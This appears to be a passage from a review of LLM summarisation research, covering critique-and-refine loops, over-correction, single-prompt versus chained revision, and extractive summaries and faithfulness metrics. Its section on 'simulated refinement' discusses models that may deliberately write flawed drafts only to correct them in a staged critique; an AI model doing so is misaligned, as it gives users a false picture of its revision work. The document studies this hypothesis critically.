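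The drop is small, at 4.44 points on FactCC and 3.32 on DAE, and the paper reports no margins of error, so these results are not enough to conclude that the loop damaged the summaries. The table also shows no sign that revision made the summaries more faithful once the first draft had the triples.

The metrics are rough as well. People rated the direct XSum summaries 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, which is hard to reconcile with a DAE score of 10.34 out of 100. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, tested DAE on XSum summaries by some of the best models before ChatGPT. Its balanced accuracy was 73.1%, where guessing would give 50%. DAE did best among the metrics they compared, with the advantage of having been trained on annotated XSum summaries, but it still made many mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that FactCC's correlation with human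 judgements of consistency on XSum was only 0.26.

Metrics of this kind may also reward copying. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added random sentences from the source to summaries that contained an error. Most of the metrics they tested then gave disproportionately higher scores even though the error remained, and the increase was often as large as for a real correction. They did not test FactCC or DAE, which could have the same weakness. Triples consist largely of the article's own words, so a summary built on them probably stays close to its wording, and a revision may then move away from it. Part of the jump to 93.68, and part of the later drop, could reflect closeness to the article's wording rather than factual accuracy. Only human ratings could settle this, and the published ones do not cover the summaries with triples.

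### Over-correction

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the evaluator might keep suggesting changes that suited its own criteria but not those of human readers. They asked expert annotators whether the summariser had followed the evaluator's suggestions and whether the edits had improved the summary.

About 90% of the edits followed the evaluator's suggestions. But after two or more rounds, annotators judged that only 50 to 60% of edits improved the summary, and this share kept falling with further rounds. The evaluator was still generating suggestions for revision at that stage. Zhang and colleagues call this over-correction. The first version of the paper reports exact figures for all rounds together. On CNN/DM, 89% of edits followed the feedback and 65% improved the summary, compared with 91% and 53% on XSum.

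So the summariser worked as intended, and the problem was the feedback, as in most of Self-Refine's failures. The other 40 to 50% of SummIt's late edits were not necessarily harmful, since some may have made no difference. But if most of them were harmful, the later rounds would have improved the summaries very little overall. For example, if 11 of 20 edits were improvements and nine were equally large setbacks, the net gain would be only two improvements.

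### Hospitals in Wales, in four drafts

The paper's worked example, from XSum, shows how a summary can get worse while each step seems reasonable. The article, as printed in the paper, has three sentences and 76 words. Dr Andrew Goodall, whom the reference summary identifies as the new chief executive of the Welsh NHS, said that hospitals might have to choose between emergency care and non-urgent surgery. He said they might decide not to schedule surgery in the first place, to focus on "front door pressures" in the peak winter months. Two hospitals, in Swansea and Bridgend, had already cancelled some operations until after Christmas.

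ChatGPT's first draft reported all of this correctly, and three revisions followed.

| Draft | Words | The evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | Shorten it, drop the specific hospitals, rephrase the choice |
| Second | 31 | Add the reason for the cancellations and the effect on patients |
| Third | 71 | Shorten it slightly |
| Fourth | 61 | No further revision |

The first revision removed the two hospitals. It left a general sentence about hospitals in Wales, followed by the statement that "some surgical procedures" had already been cancelled, which a reader could easily take to mean cancellations across the country. The revision also changed "choose between" emergency care and surgery to "prioritize" emergency care over surgery, so the summary now gave the outcome of the choice Goodall had described. This shift is slight, because the article's second sentence points towards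 that outcome, but the summary no longer included the option of not scheduling operations at all. The draft would probably pass a faithfulness metric, because the article supports what is left, but it has lost coverage and precision.

The second revision did more damage. The evaluator suggested adding the effect on patients, although the article mentions none and the evaluator's instructions allowed it to request only information in the article. The summariser had to follow every suggestion, so it added unsupported claims. The third draft states that the cancellations "may cause inconvenience to patients" but are necessary to keep emergency care from being overwhelmed. The inconvenience is a safe guess, but nobody in the article says the cancellations are necessary. Both claims are extrinsic hallucinations, yet the evaluator's feedback praised the draft for including the potential impact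 on patients.

In the last revision, the summariser cut ten words but kept both additions. Goodall now "emphasizes the importance" of focusing on front door pressures, so a remark about what hospitals might decide has become a recommendation. The word "already" is also gone, so it is less clear that any operations had been cancelled at the time. The evaluator approved this version and ended the loop.

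The final summary is six words longer than the first draft, although two of the three requests were for a shorter text. It omits the two places where something had actually happened and adds an opinion. It is also less faithful than the first draft.

The example in the first version of the paper has a milder form of the same problem. The article reports that Stoke City and West Ham are interested in the footballer Pedro Obiang. The evaluator asked for a clearer statement about negotiations between the clubs, although the article does not describe any. This time the summariser wrote that the status of the negotiations was unknown instead of inventing an answer. The evaluator called this statement helpful, but readers learn nothing from it and may assume that negotiations are under way.

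In both examples, the evaluator asked for facts that the article did not contain. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues chose them to illustrate the method, not its failures.

### When to stop

Stopping earlier would have helped in the Welsh example, but the evaluator could not be relied on to signal a stop because it rated the invented material as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues call for better stopping criteria and suggest involving a person in the process. That person would have to review drafts during the rounds or compare the summary with the article, because the fourth draft reads well on its own.

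The problem persists with stronger models. In *What's Wrong?* (2024), GPT-4 revised meeting summaries for ten rounds. Some summaries improved beyond the first round, mostly because the model filled in omissions, but the gains levelled off quickly. Other summaries became much worse, with more repetition and hallucination. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), co-written by one of SummIt's creators, applies the method with GPT-4.1. It adds what it describes as early stopping to prevent over-refinement, but the loop still ends when the evaluator gives a stop signal or the rounds run out. *LongSumEval* (2026), which covers refining summaries of long documents, still lists better stopping criteria as future work.

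## One prompt or three: whether the model really revises

SummIt used separate calls to write, criticise and revise. A simpler and probably more common approach is to add a line such as "critique and revise before answering" to an ordinary prompt, so that the model drafts, critiques and revises in one reply. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, compared the two approaches and found that separate calls produced better summaries. They suspected that in a single reply the model only imitates revision, putting faults in the draft so that the critique can find them.

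### The two designs

In prompt chaining, the model gets three prompts in turn. Paraphrased, they are:

1. Summarise this article to meet this requirement.
2. Here are the article, the requirement and a summary. Criticise the summary and suggest improvements.
3. Here are the article, the requirement, the summary and the critique. Revise the summary to deal with every issue and include every suggestion.

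A stepwise prompt asks for the same work in one call:

> Summarise this article to meet this requirement. First, draft a summary. Then criticise it and suggest improvements. Then revise the draft to deal with every point. Return the draft, the critique and the revision.

Chaining uses more tokens, mainly because each of its three prompts includes the article. The first chained prompt asks only for a summary, so the draft is an ordinary direct summary. With the stepwise prompt, the model already has the instructions for the critique and revision when it starts the draft.

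### What the comparison found

The test used InstruSum, a dataset of 100 BBC news articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words, each paired with a requirement for the summary. The requirement may be to give particular information, to use a format such as a bullet list, or to provide a high-level overview. The models were early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mixtral 8×7B, an open model. All three are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

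GPT-4 was also the judge. It read the article, the requirement and two summaries in random order, explained its decision, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. Sun and colleagues compared every summary with GPT-4's direct summary of the same article. The table gives wins and losses out of 100, and the rest were ties.

| Model | Direct summary | Stepwise draft | Stepwise revision | Chained revision |
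|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | (baseline) | 34–26 | 53–18 | 77–9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12–66 | 10–76 | 12–75 | 21–62 |
| Mixtral | 18–55 | 12–59 | 19–56 | 27–52 |

The chained revision did best for all three models. The stepwise revision, in which the model drafts, criticises and revises in one reply, clearly improved on the direct summary only for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it was about as good as the direct summary or slightly worse.

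Sun and colleagues also had two versions of GPT-4 compare chained and stepwise revisions. One preferred the chained revision by 49 to 20, with 31 ties, and the other by 29 to 10, with 61 ties. Both leads are too large to be chance, but the size of the advantage depends on the judge.

Two postgraduate students compared the revisions for 30 of the articles and also preferred the chained ones, by 14 to 8 for GPT-4, 16 to 9 for GPT-3.5 and 11 to 3 for Mixtral. None of these leads is statistically significant alone. The combined result of 41 to 20 is unlikely to be chance, although the three sets probably cover the same articles and so are not fully independent. Sun and colleagues suggest that chaining may help more with better models, because it lost fewer of the human comparisons with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but the difference was only one loss, and chaining also won two fewer comparisons with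 GPT-4.

The judges rated overall quality, missing information and irrelevant information. They did not score faithfulness separately, so the experiment shows little about whether either design removes factual errors. The experiment also did not include refinement without feedback as a control, which accounted for most of the gain in Scheurer and colleagues' larger Reddit experiment.

### Simulated refinement

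Sun and colleagues use the term simulated refinement for when a model "intentionally produce[s] errors only to subsequently correct them". In the bridge story, a model might write "six months" in its draft and then change it to "six weeks" in the revision. This would look like a successful correction, but the user gains nothing if the model would have written "six weeks" in a direct summary.

A prompt that announces a critique may make a flawed draft more likely, even if the model doesn't intend to write one. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, and in most text where a critique follows a draft, the draft has flaws.

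Training could have a similar effect. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that rewarding only the final answer does not penalise a model for abandoning a correct answer and then recovering it. They found that models trained only for accuracy did this increasingly often. Their tests used questions with checkable answers, so the results show only that such a habit can develop.

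In the summarising experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both wrote worse drafts under the stepwise prompt than when asked only for a summary, and revision brought them roughly back to the level of the direct summary. Simulated refinement would produce this pattern, but the drops are small for a test with 100 articles. GPT-3.5's drafts lost ten more comparisons than its direct summaries, and Mixtral's lost four more.

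GPT-4 does not fit the pattern. Its stepwise draft beat its direct summary by 34 to 26, a lead that could be chance but is no sign of a weakened draft. Yet GPT-4 also had the widest gap between stepwise and chained revisions, so a weak draft cannot fully explain the stepwise prompt's poorer results.

Sun and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's critiques with MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4 to rate how factual and how comprehensive a critique is.

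| GPT-3.5's critiques | Factual accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 78.91 | 43.29 | 52.48 |
| Chained | 40.21 | 25.62 | 24.79 |

The stepwise critiques scored twice as high as the chained ones, but the revisions that followed them were worse. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was only simulating revision, since a fault put there to be found is easy to criticise. But a draft that was bad for any other reason would also be easy to criticise, and the two sets of critiques concern different drafts. If GPT-3.5 wrote its best summaries after its worst critiques, the gain may also have come mostly from a second attempt at the summary.

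### Other explanations

Length is one possible explanation for these results. GPT-4's direct summaries averaged 113 words, its stepwise drafts 126, its stepwise revisions 146 and its chained revisions 174, and their wins increase in the same order. Mixtral's wins also increase with length, from 111 words for the stepwise drafts to 127 for the chained revisions, and GPT-3.5's nearly follow this pattern. As with the Reddit summaries, the extra words may be better coverage or padding. The judge preferred GPT-4's chained revisions to its direct summaries by 57 to 5 on missing information, but preferred the direct summaries by 42 to 19 on irrelevant information. Length is a less convincing explanation for Mixtral, because its chained revisions were only three words longer than its stepwise revisions.

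A model may do each task less well when one prompt asks for several, because its attention is spread over them. Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends separate prompts partly for this reason. *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) reports a test in which models completed a chain of reasoning and answered a question, either in one call or in two. Separate calls raised the share of exactly correct answers from 58.7% to 64.2% for the small model Gemma 2 9B, and from 63.1% to 64.7% for GPT-4o mini. The test involved no critique, so simulated refinement cannot explain the gain.

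*Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) reports that a single long prompt for writing research digests failed in three of six runs. In two of those, the model grouped and summarised the papers but never wrote the final synthesis. The chained version's "100% success rate" comes from a single run, so the failures are more informative than the comparison.

If divided attention were the main cause, a stepwise prompt should harm stronger models' summaries less. The human ratings of the InstruSum summaries show no clear trend like this. In GPT-4's judgements, the gap between prompts is largest for GPT-4's own summaries, but this is hard to interpret because the weaker models lost most comparisons with the baseline under either prompt.

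Stepwise prompts and chains differ in who seems to have written the draft. In a stepwise reply, the draft is part of the model's own unfinished answer, while in a chain it arrives in the user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors in both places and tested 14 open models without built-in reasoning. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. This would suggest that stepwise prompts produce worse critiques, but GPT-3.5's critiques were better with a stepwise prompt. However, Tsui didn't tell the models to look for errors, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. An explicit request for a critique may have a similar effect.

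Separate prompts could also help by removing the earlier conversation, but there is little evidence for this. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. A reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) put the scores at 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

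GPT-4 wrote, criticised, revised and judged the summaries, so a simple bias towards its own writing cannot explain why it preferred one set to another. But a separate critique may have moved the summaries further towards the kind GPT-4 rates highly, and the second judge was another version of the same model. The students' ratings are the only independent check, and they cover 30 articles.

### An experiment that would separate them

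A better test would start with the draft and vary only what the prompt says will follow. Simulated refinement and divided attention then predict different results:

| The prompt asks for | If the model stages its revision | If attention is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Normal draft | Normal draft |
| A summary, with notice that later calls will criticise and revise it | Worse draft | Normal draft |
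| A summary and two unrelated tasks of similar length | Normal draft | Worse draft |
| A draft, a critique and a revision | Worse draft | Worse draft |

The second row matters most because the model writes only the draft but knows that a critique is coming. If it stages its revision, these drafts should have extra errors, most of which the model later names in its own critique. Errors from divided attention should be harder for it to find.

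The researchers would then swap the drafts, giving stepwise drafts to a separate critic and reviser and inserting direct summaries into a stepwise reply for the model to criticise and revise. Tsui's method of placing text in a model's own reply makes this insertion possible with open models. If the stepwise prompt still produced worse revisions from identical drafts, the problem would be in the critique or the revision.

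All the summaries should have the same word limit, which would remove most of the effect of length. People who do not know which prompt produced a summary should check each sentence against the article and count the key facts, so that the test measures faithfulness and coverage as well as preference. The test also needs more articles, because detecting a true preference of 60 to 40 with 80% probability takes about 200 comparisons that do not end in a tie.

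### No repeat on reasoning models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between one prompt and three on reasoning models, which reason in hidden text before they answer. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models revise their summaries in a second call, but did not test putting all the steps in one prompt.

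The closest recent comparison is in mathematics. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested a small math-focused language model with self-critique in one pass and in separate calls. At the lowest randomness setting that all the methods shared, the model solved 78.8% of problems in the MATH benchmark when it answered directly, 77.2% with a one-pass critique and 77.9% with separate calls. With separate calls, it could try again up to eight times, so its small lead over the one-pass version may come from the retries and not the separation.

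Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models do not habitually plant errors to correct later. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. If the models had been planting errors, such corrections would have been common. But nobody had told these models to criticise a draft, and that is the instruction suspected of leading models to plant errors.

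A repeat would also need a new baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models. A "direct" summary from one of these models may already have gone through a draft and a revision that the user never sees.

### Adding "critique and revise" to a prompt

The added line may still help. GPT-4's stepwise revisions beat its direct summaries by 53 to 18, though the replies were longer. The line did not clearly help the two weaker models, and there is no comparable test of current ones. Anyone who relies on it can check whether it helps by running the same prompt without it on a few documents and comparing the final summaries. Comparing the revision with the draft in the same reply is misleading, because the instruction may have made the draft worse.

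Whether the model revises also depends on the prompt's wording. Sun and colleagues had the model write out the draft, the critique and the final summary. If a prompt asks a model without hidden reasoning to show only the final summary, the model writes no draft or critique and has nothing to revise.

When errors would have serious consequences, it is safer to ask for a summary without mentioning any later steps, then give the model the article and summary in a new conversation and ask it to identify unsupported claims and omissions. The last prompt should let the model reject bad suggestions. Both designs tested here told it to adopt every suggestion, as SummIt's prompt did. Even separate calls do not guarantee a revision. When *ATLAS* (2026) ran Self-Refine on a set of questions with a separate critic that could end the loop, the critic accepted most first drafts.

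## Extractive summaries made with language models

Extraction is meant to prevent the unsupported claims that a critique-and-refine loop is meant to catch after the model has written them. A model that only copies sentences cannot, for example, change "six weeks" to "six months". Extraction also needs no critic and usually takes a single call. However, the copied sentences come from a text written for another purpose, and they can mislead readers out of context.

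### Choosing sentences without a language model

The simplest method is to copy the opening of the document. Lead-3, a common baseline for news, takes the first three sentences. This works well because journalists put the main facts first. For the bridge story, it would cover four of the five key facts but miss the bus diversion, which comes later.

Other methods rank sentences by centrality, meaning how closely each one resembles the rest of the document. TextRank, a well-known example, gives sentence i this score:

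score(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σⱼ [score(j) × w(i, j) ÷ W(j)]

Here w(i, j) is the similarity between sentences i and j, usually measured by shared words, and W(j) is the sum of j's similarities to all other sentences. A program gives every sentence the same starting score and repeats the calculation until the scores stabilize. A sentence ranks highly if it resembles many others, especially others that rank highly.

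The method can miss important sentences. In the bridge story, the sentence about the repairs contains two of the five key facts, but it shares no words with any other sentence, leaving aside words such as "the" and "will", so it ties for last place with the sentence about the petition. In comparison, the first sentence shares "bridge" with the fifth and "cracks" with the second, and the fourth shares "county" with the second and "road" with the fifth.

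Training an extractive model requires labels that show which source sentences to copy. News datasets have human-written summaries but not these labels, so a program creates them by selecting the source sentences that together give the highest ROUGE score against the human summary. This selection is known as the oracle. The model then learns to predict which sentences are in the oracle, which gives it an advantage in any later comparison by ROUGE.

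### Asking a language model to choose

A language model can select sentences without this training. Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, describe several ways to do it:

- A program numbers the sentences, and the model returns the numbers of those it selects.
- The model copies out the passages it selects.
- The model repeats the whole text with labels on the selected parts, which is too expensive for long documents.
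- The model copies passages under constrained decoding, which allows it to produce only text that occurs in the source. Users who reach a model through a company's interface cannot usually do this.

The safest way to extract whole sentences is to number them and have the model reply with the numbers of those it selects. The program then prints the sentences itself, so the model may choose badly but cannot alter the text. The program only has to check that the numbers exist and that there are as many as the prompt asked for. Numbering does not work for parts of sentences, which the model has to copy.

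Models sometimes fail to copy exactly, even when the prompt tells them to. A program can detect this by standardizing spacing and quotation marks, then searching the source for each selection. If the search fails, fuzzy matching can find the closest passage. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, checks the model's quotations this way. It looks for stretches of the quotation in which at least 60% of the tokens match the source, and halves the score if the matches are far apart. It flags any quotation it cannot find and downgrades judgements that depended on that quotation.

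A threshold like this works for locating a passage but is too loose to confirm that the model copied it exactly. If a model copied the sentence about the bridge repairs with "months" instead of "weeks", eight of its nine words would still match. It is safer to use the fuzzy match only to find the passage and then print the source's own words, as Amar and colleagues do.

Passages copied exactly from a source can still be poorly chosen. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested how well models select the parts of research papers that answer a search query. On a measure that balances missed words against wrongly selected ones, the best language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. An extractor with only 150 million parameters scored 53.6, also beating Qwen 3.6 35B, the language model whose selections it was trained on.

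The small extractor did well mainly because it selected less. Of the 100 excerpts in the test, 53 had nothing relevant to the query. The extractor selected nothing from 60 excerpts, while Mistral Small, whose prompt encouraged broad selection, selected nothing from only 35. The test did not include the leading proprietary models, and the researchers marked the correct passages themselves, a task they describe as subjective. The test also differs from summarising, where there is always something to select.

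### ChatGPT as an extractor

Zhang, Liu and Zhang, who also created SummIt, ran an early test of ChatGPT as an extractor in *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023). They used gpt-3.5-turbo on CNN/DM, XSum, Reddit posts and PubMed papers. For PubMed, each paper's introduction was the source and its abstract was the reference summary. They report sampling 1,000 examples from each test set, although they give the size of the Reddit test set as 645.

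The prompt specified how many sentences ChatGPT should extract as the summary: three for CNN/DM, two for XSum and Reddit, and six for PubMed. It did not require exact copies, and the paper reports no check for them. In the only extract the paper prints in full for this prompt, from an article about the tightrope walker Nik Wallenda, ChatGPT dropped the words "Tough challenge:", probably part of a photo caption, from the start of a sentence. The change is harmless, but a check for exact matches would have caught it.

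The same extract shows that copying can waste space. Two of its three sentences say that the wheel will be moving during the walk on 29 April, and none mentions Wallenda's earlier walks over Niagara Falls and the Grand Canyon. A writer could have merged the two sentences and used the space for the earlier walks.

The table compares ChatGPT's extracts with those of MatchSum, a trained extractor, and with ChatGPT's direct summaries. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by the LLM judge's score.

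| Dataset | MatchSum extract | ChatGPT extract | ChatGPT direct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 44.41 / 3.28 | 39.25 / 3.24 | 38.48 / 3.46 |
| XSum | 24.86 / 2.60 | 19.85 / 2.67 | 26.30 / 3.47 |
| Reddit | 25.09 / 1.82 | 21.40 / 1.87 | 24.64 / 2.43 |
| PubMed | 41.21 / 2.03 | 36.15 / 2.12 | 36.05 / 2.70 |

MatchSum scored about four to five points higher than ChatGPT's extracts on ROUGE-1. The judge scored them almost equally, with ChatGPT slightly behind on CNN/DM and less than 0.1 ahead on the other datasets. Zhang, Liu and Zhang describe this as higher performance by ChatGPT, which overstates the difference.

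The judge scored the direct summaries 0.22 to 0.80 points higher than the extracts on all four datasets. Self-bias may have contributed, because the judge was gpt-3.5-turbo, which had also written the direct summaries. It compared each summary with the reference summary, not with the source, so its scores don't measure faithfulness.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt closed more than half of ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 gap to MatchSum on CNN/DM, but lowered its score on XSum. On CNN/DM, ChatGPT also chose sentences near the start of the article more often than the oracle did, and the worked examples strengthened this tendency. It may therefore have been partly replicating Lead-3, which is less expensive to run.

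### Writing a summary from an extract

Zhang, Liu and Zhang also tested extract-then-generate. In a second call, ChatGPT received the document and its own extract, with instructions to revise the extract and keep its information. This closely resembles refinement without feedback, except that it starts from copied sentences instead of a draft.

| Dataset | FactCC, direct | FactCC, extract-then-generate | Judge, direct | Judge, extract-then-generate |
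|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 6.35 | 51.65 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| XSum | 5.42 | 55.73 | 3.47 | 2.28 |
| Reddit | 9.46 | 60.40 | 2.43 | 2.60 |
| PubMed | 8.37 | 26.38 | 2.70 | 2.81 |

FactCC rose sharply on every dataset. QuestEval, a faithfulness metric based on questions and answers, also rose on all four, but only by 1.5 to 8.7 points. When ChatGPT worked from the oracle's sentences instead of those it had selected, the FactCC scores were nearly the same, so the FactCC gain did not depend on finding the best sentences.

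The paper concludes that quality stayed similar or even improved, but two of its baselines appear to be wrong. Its table of extract-then-generate results lists the judge's scores for direct summaries as 3.24 on CNN/DM and 2.67 on XSum, which are the scores for extracts in the main results. The main results and the SummIt paper both list direct summaries at 3.46 and 3.47, the figures used in the table above. Against these baselines, extract-then-generate summaries score only slightly higher on CNN/DM and more than a point lower on XSum.

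The FactCC gains are also hard to interpret. SummIt reported a score of 28.00 for direct XSum summaries by the same model, about five times the 5.42 reported here. The samples and prompts may differ, but a gap this large makes the absolute scores hard to trust. Some of the gain may come from copying, because an extract keeps the model close to the article's wording, as the fact triples do in SummIt. In the Wallenda example, three of the four sentences in the extract-then-generate summary are exact copies from the article, and the summary is about twice as long as the extract.

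Zhang, Liu and Zhang did not measure how faithful the plain extracts were or collect human ratings, so their results cannot show whether ChatGPT wrote more accurately from an extract or just copied more.

### A three-way comparison with GPT-4o

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) measured the faithfulness of extracts, direct summaries and extract-then-generate summaries in question answering. GPT-4o summarised documents for a given question, so that a later step could answer the question from the summaries. One dataset, ASQA, has 948 factual questions with short Wikipedia passages. The other, LFQA, has only 45 questions, but its sources average about 9,100 tokens per question.

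MiniCheck measured how well each source document supported its summary. ROUGE-L compared the summaries with the correct answers, using the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. A summary that resembles the answer therefore scores high on ROUGE-L, even if it is a poor general summary of the document.

| Summary | ASQA: MiniCheck | ASQA: ROUGE-L | LFQA: MiniCheck | LFQA: ROUGE-L | Average: MiniCheck | Average: ROUGE-L |
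|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92.5 | 27.4 | 89.6 | 37.2 | 91.1 | 32.3 |
| Extractive | 92.0 | 24.1 | 97.8 | 32.0 | 94.9 | 28.1 |
| Extract-then-generate | 94.5 | 25.3 | 95.1 | 35.0 | 94.8 | 30.1 |

On average, extracts scored highest on MiniCheck and direct summaries scored highest on ROUGE-L. Extract-then-generate came second on both. Wan and colleagues call it an effective compromise, but the results arguably favour it more than that. Extracts led on MiniCheck by only 0.1 points. That lead comes entirely from the 45 LFQA questions, and extracts scored lowest of the three on ASQA. The average gives both datasets equal weight. If it were weighted by the number of questions, extract-then-generate would lead on MiniCheck with about 94.5, and the other two would have about 92.

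A score of 92.0 is surprisingly low for copied sentences. A source supports any sentence copied exactly from it, so exact copies would score 100 on a perfect metric. The prompt for GPT-4o was to copy the sentences exactly, but the paper reports no check that it did. Either GPT-4o changed some of them or MiniCheck wrongly rejected some exact copies.

Extracts also helped GPT-4o write answers with better-supported citations. When it answered ASQA questions directly from the summaries, its score for how well the cited documents supported the answers was 66.4 with extracts, 64.0 with extract-then-generate summaries and 60.7 with direct summaries. The order was the same on LFQA.

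### When copied sentences mislead

A sentence copied without its surrounding text can change meaning. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such changes in 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from 100 CNN/DM articles. Two people from a team of four, which included two of the researchers, labelled each summary. The team found at least one of five types of error in 30.3% of the summaries.

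| Error | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar word refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "They will soon be sent back" means a ship's crew in the article, but the ship and its crew in the summary |
| A pronoun or similar word has no clear referent | 15.4% | After a sentence about a regulator and a gas company, "its website" could belong to either |
| Two passages seem connected but are not | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs into "to clean up the trash", as if the cleaning had killed them |
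| A passage lacks context that it needs | 10.7% | A summary about Mount Everest begins "But they do leave their trash" |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | A summary of an eating contest describes the football players and wrestlers but leaves out the woman who beat them |

Lost qualifications can be more serious than stray pronouns. One article says that early news reports called the Busby sisters the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, then corrects those reports because a couple in San Antonio had quintuplet girls in 1959. A system that copies parts of sentences kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". This dropped the attribution to early reports, the limit to one country and the correction, so the summary stated a claim that the article refutes as fact.

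The rate of unfaithful summaries is 30.3% only if the definition includes summaries that the source formally supports but readers may misunderstand. At most 5.1% of summaries had wrong referents or false connections, the two errors that give a summary a meaning the source does not entail. Zhang, Wan and Bansal use the broader definition, and the quintuplets example, which they classed as missing context, is a good argument for it. A summary that opens with an unexplained "But", however, is closer to a coherence problem.

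Extraction still compares well with the abstractive systems of the time. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite two earlier studies of abstractive summaries on CNN/DM. One found that the source did not entail about 30% of the summaries. The other, which also counted errors of reference and connection, found about 42% unfaithful.

The error rate varied widely with the selection method. The last column gives the average number of error types that people found per summary.

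| Method of selection | ROUGE-2 | FactCC | Error types per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences (Lead-3) | 13.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Trained extractor (MatchSum) | 15.42 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Centrality (TextRank) | 11.06 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Oracle, whole sentences | 25.09 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Oracle, parts of sentences | 33.38 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

Lead-3 made the fewest errors because it keeps neighbouring sentences together. The oracles, which choose text for its similarity to the human summary, had the highest ROUGE scores and the most errors. Sentences from the middle of an article are more likely to depend on what came before, and joining parts of sentences creates further false connections.

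None of the 16 systems was a prompted language model. ChatGPT tends to pick early sentences, which might prevent some of these errors, and a capable model could be told to avoid sentences that make no sense alone. But the ChatGPT study did not check for such errors, so their rate in ChatGPT's extracts is unknown.

A program can repair some of the errors. Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote one that compares what a word refers to in the article and in the summary. It flagged 32 referents as wrong, 28 of them correctly, and missed about half of the errors that people had found. It then replaced each faulty word with the first mention of the correct person or thing, which fixed 16 of the 28 errors. In the ship story, it changed "They" to "the crew members'", which is accurate but ungrammatical. A language model could make these replacements more fluently, but someone would then have to check the new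 wording.

### Why faithfulness metrics favour copied text

FactCC gave most of these systems nearly perfect scores because it had learned to accept any sentence from the source. Its training examples were source sentences labelled as faithful and altered source sentences labelled as unfaithful. SummaC has a similar weakness, since a copied sentence always matches itself. DAE, which SummIt also used, checks grammatical links within sentences, but extraction errors arise between sentences.

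Across the 1,600 summaries, FactCC scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the number of error types that people found, and DAE scores had a correlation of 0.05. BERTScore had the highest correlation among the existing metrics, at 0.37. ExtEval, a metric that Zhang, Wan and Bansal designed to detect stray pronouns, linking words without context and changes in sentiment, reached 0.54. That result may be inflated, because they chose its word lists from terms that were frequent in the same data.

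The bias towards copying also affects comparisons between abstractive summaries. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that models that copied more words from the article tended to score higher on every faithfulness metric it examined. A higher score may therefore mean that a model writes more accurately, or only that it copies more.

Even a summary that a model writes in the ordinary way can contain a lot of copying. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that 30 to 40% of the sentences in GPT-4's and Claude 2's summaries of financial reports were almost verbatim from the source. The share was 31% for Claude 2.0 and 42% for Claude 2.1, so it can change considerably between versions of a model.

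Experiments on critique-and-refine loops that rely on these metrics should therefore also report how much of each summary the model copied.

### The cost in readability

Copied text can also be unpleasant to read. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models summarise the abstracts and claims of 30 patents, creating a dataset called PatentSumEval. Three master's students in computer science and engineering rated the 180 summaries from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then examined the summaries that scored 2 or lower on any of these.

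Three of the models, HUPD-T5, XLNet and BART, mostly copied long phrases or whole sentences. Their summaries had high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity. HUPD-T5, a model specialised in patents, had the worst problems because it joined copied fragments without making them fit together.

This analysis is only indirect evidence about extraction with current language models. It does not give separate clarity scores for each model, and the three that copied were older models, not language models instructed to select sentences. A model that returned complete sentences would at least avoid joining fragments. Patents are also hard to read, so sentences copied from them are too.

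Rewriting caused worse errors in the same dataset. One patent abbreviated "Radio Interface Based Synchronization" as RIBS, and LongT5, another of the six models, turned this into "bribs coordination". Changing a term in a patent can change what the patent covers, so an awkward sentence copied exactly may be more useful than a readable paraphrase.

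## Refinement compared with direct, extract-first and human-written summaries

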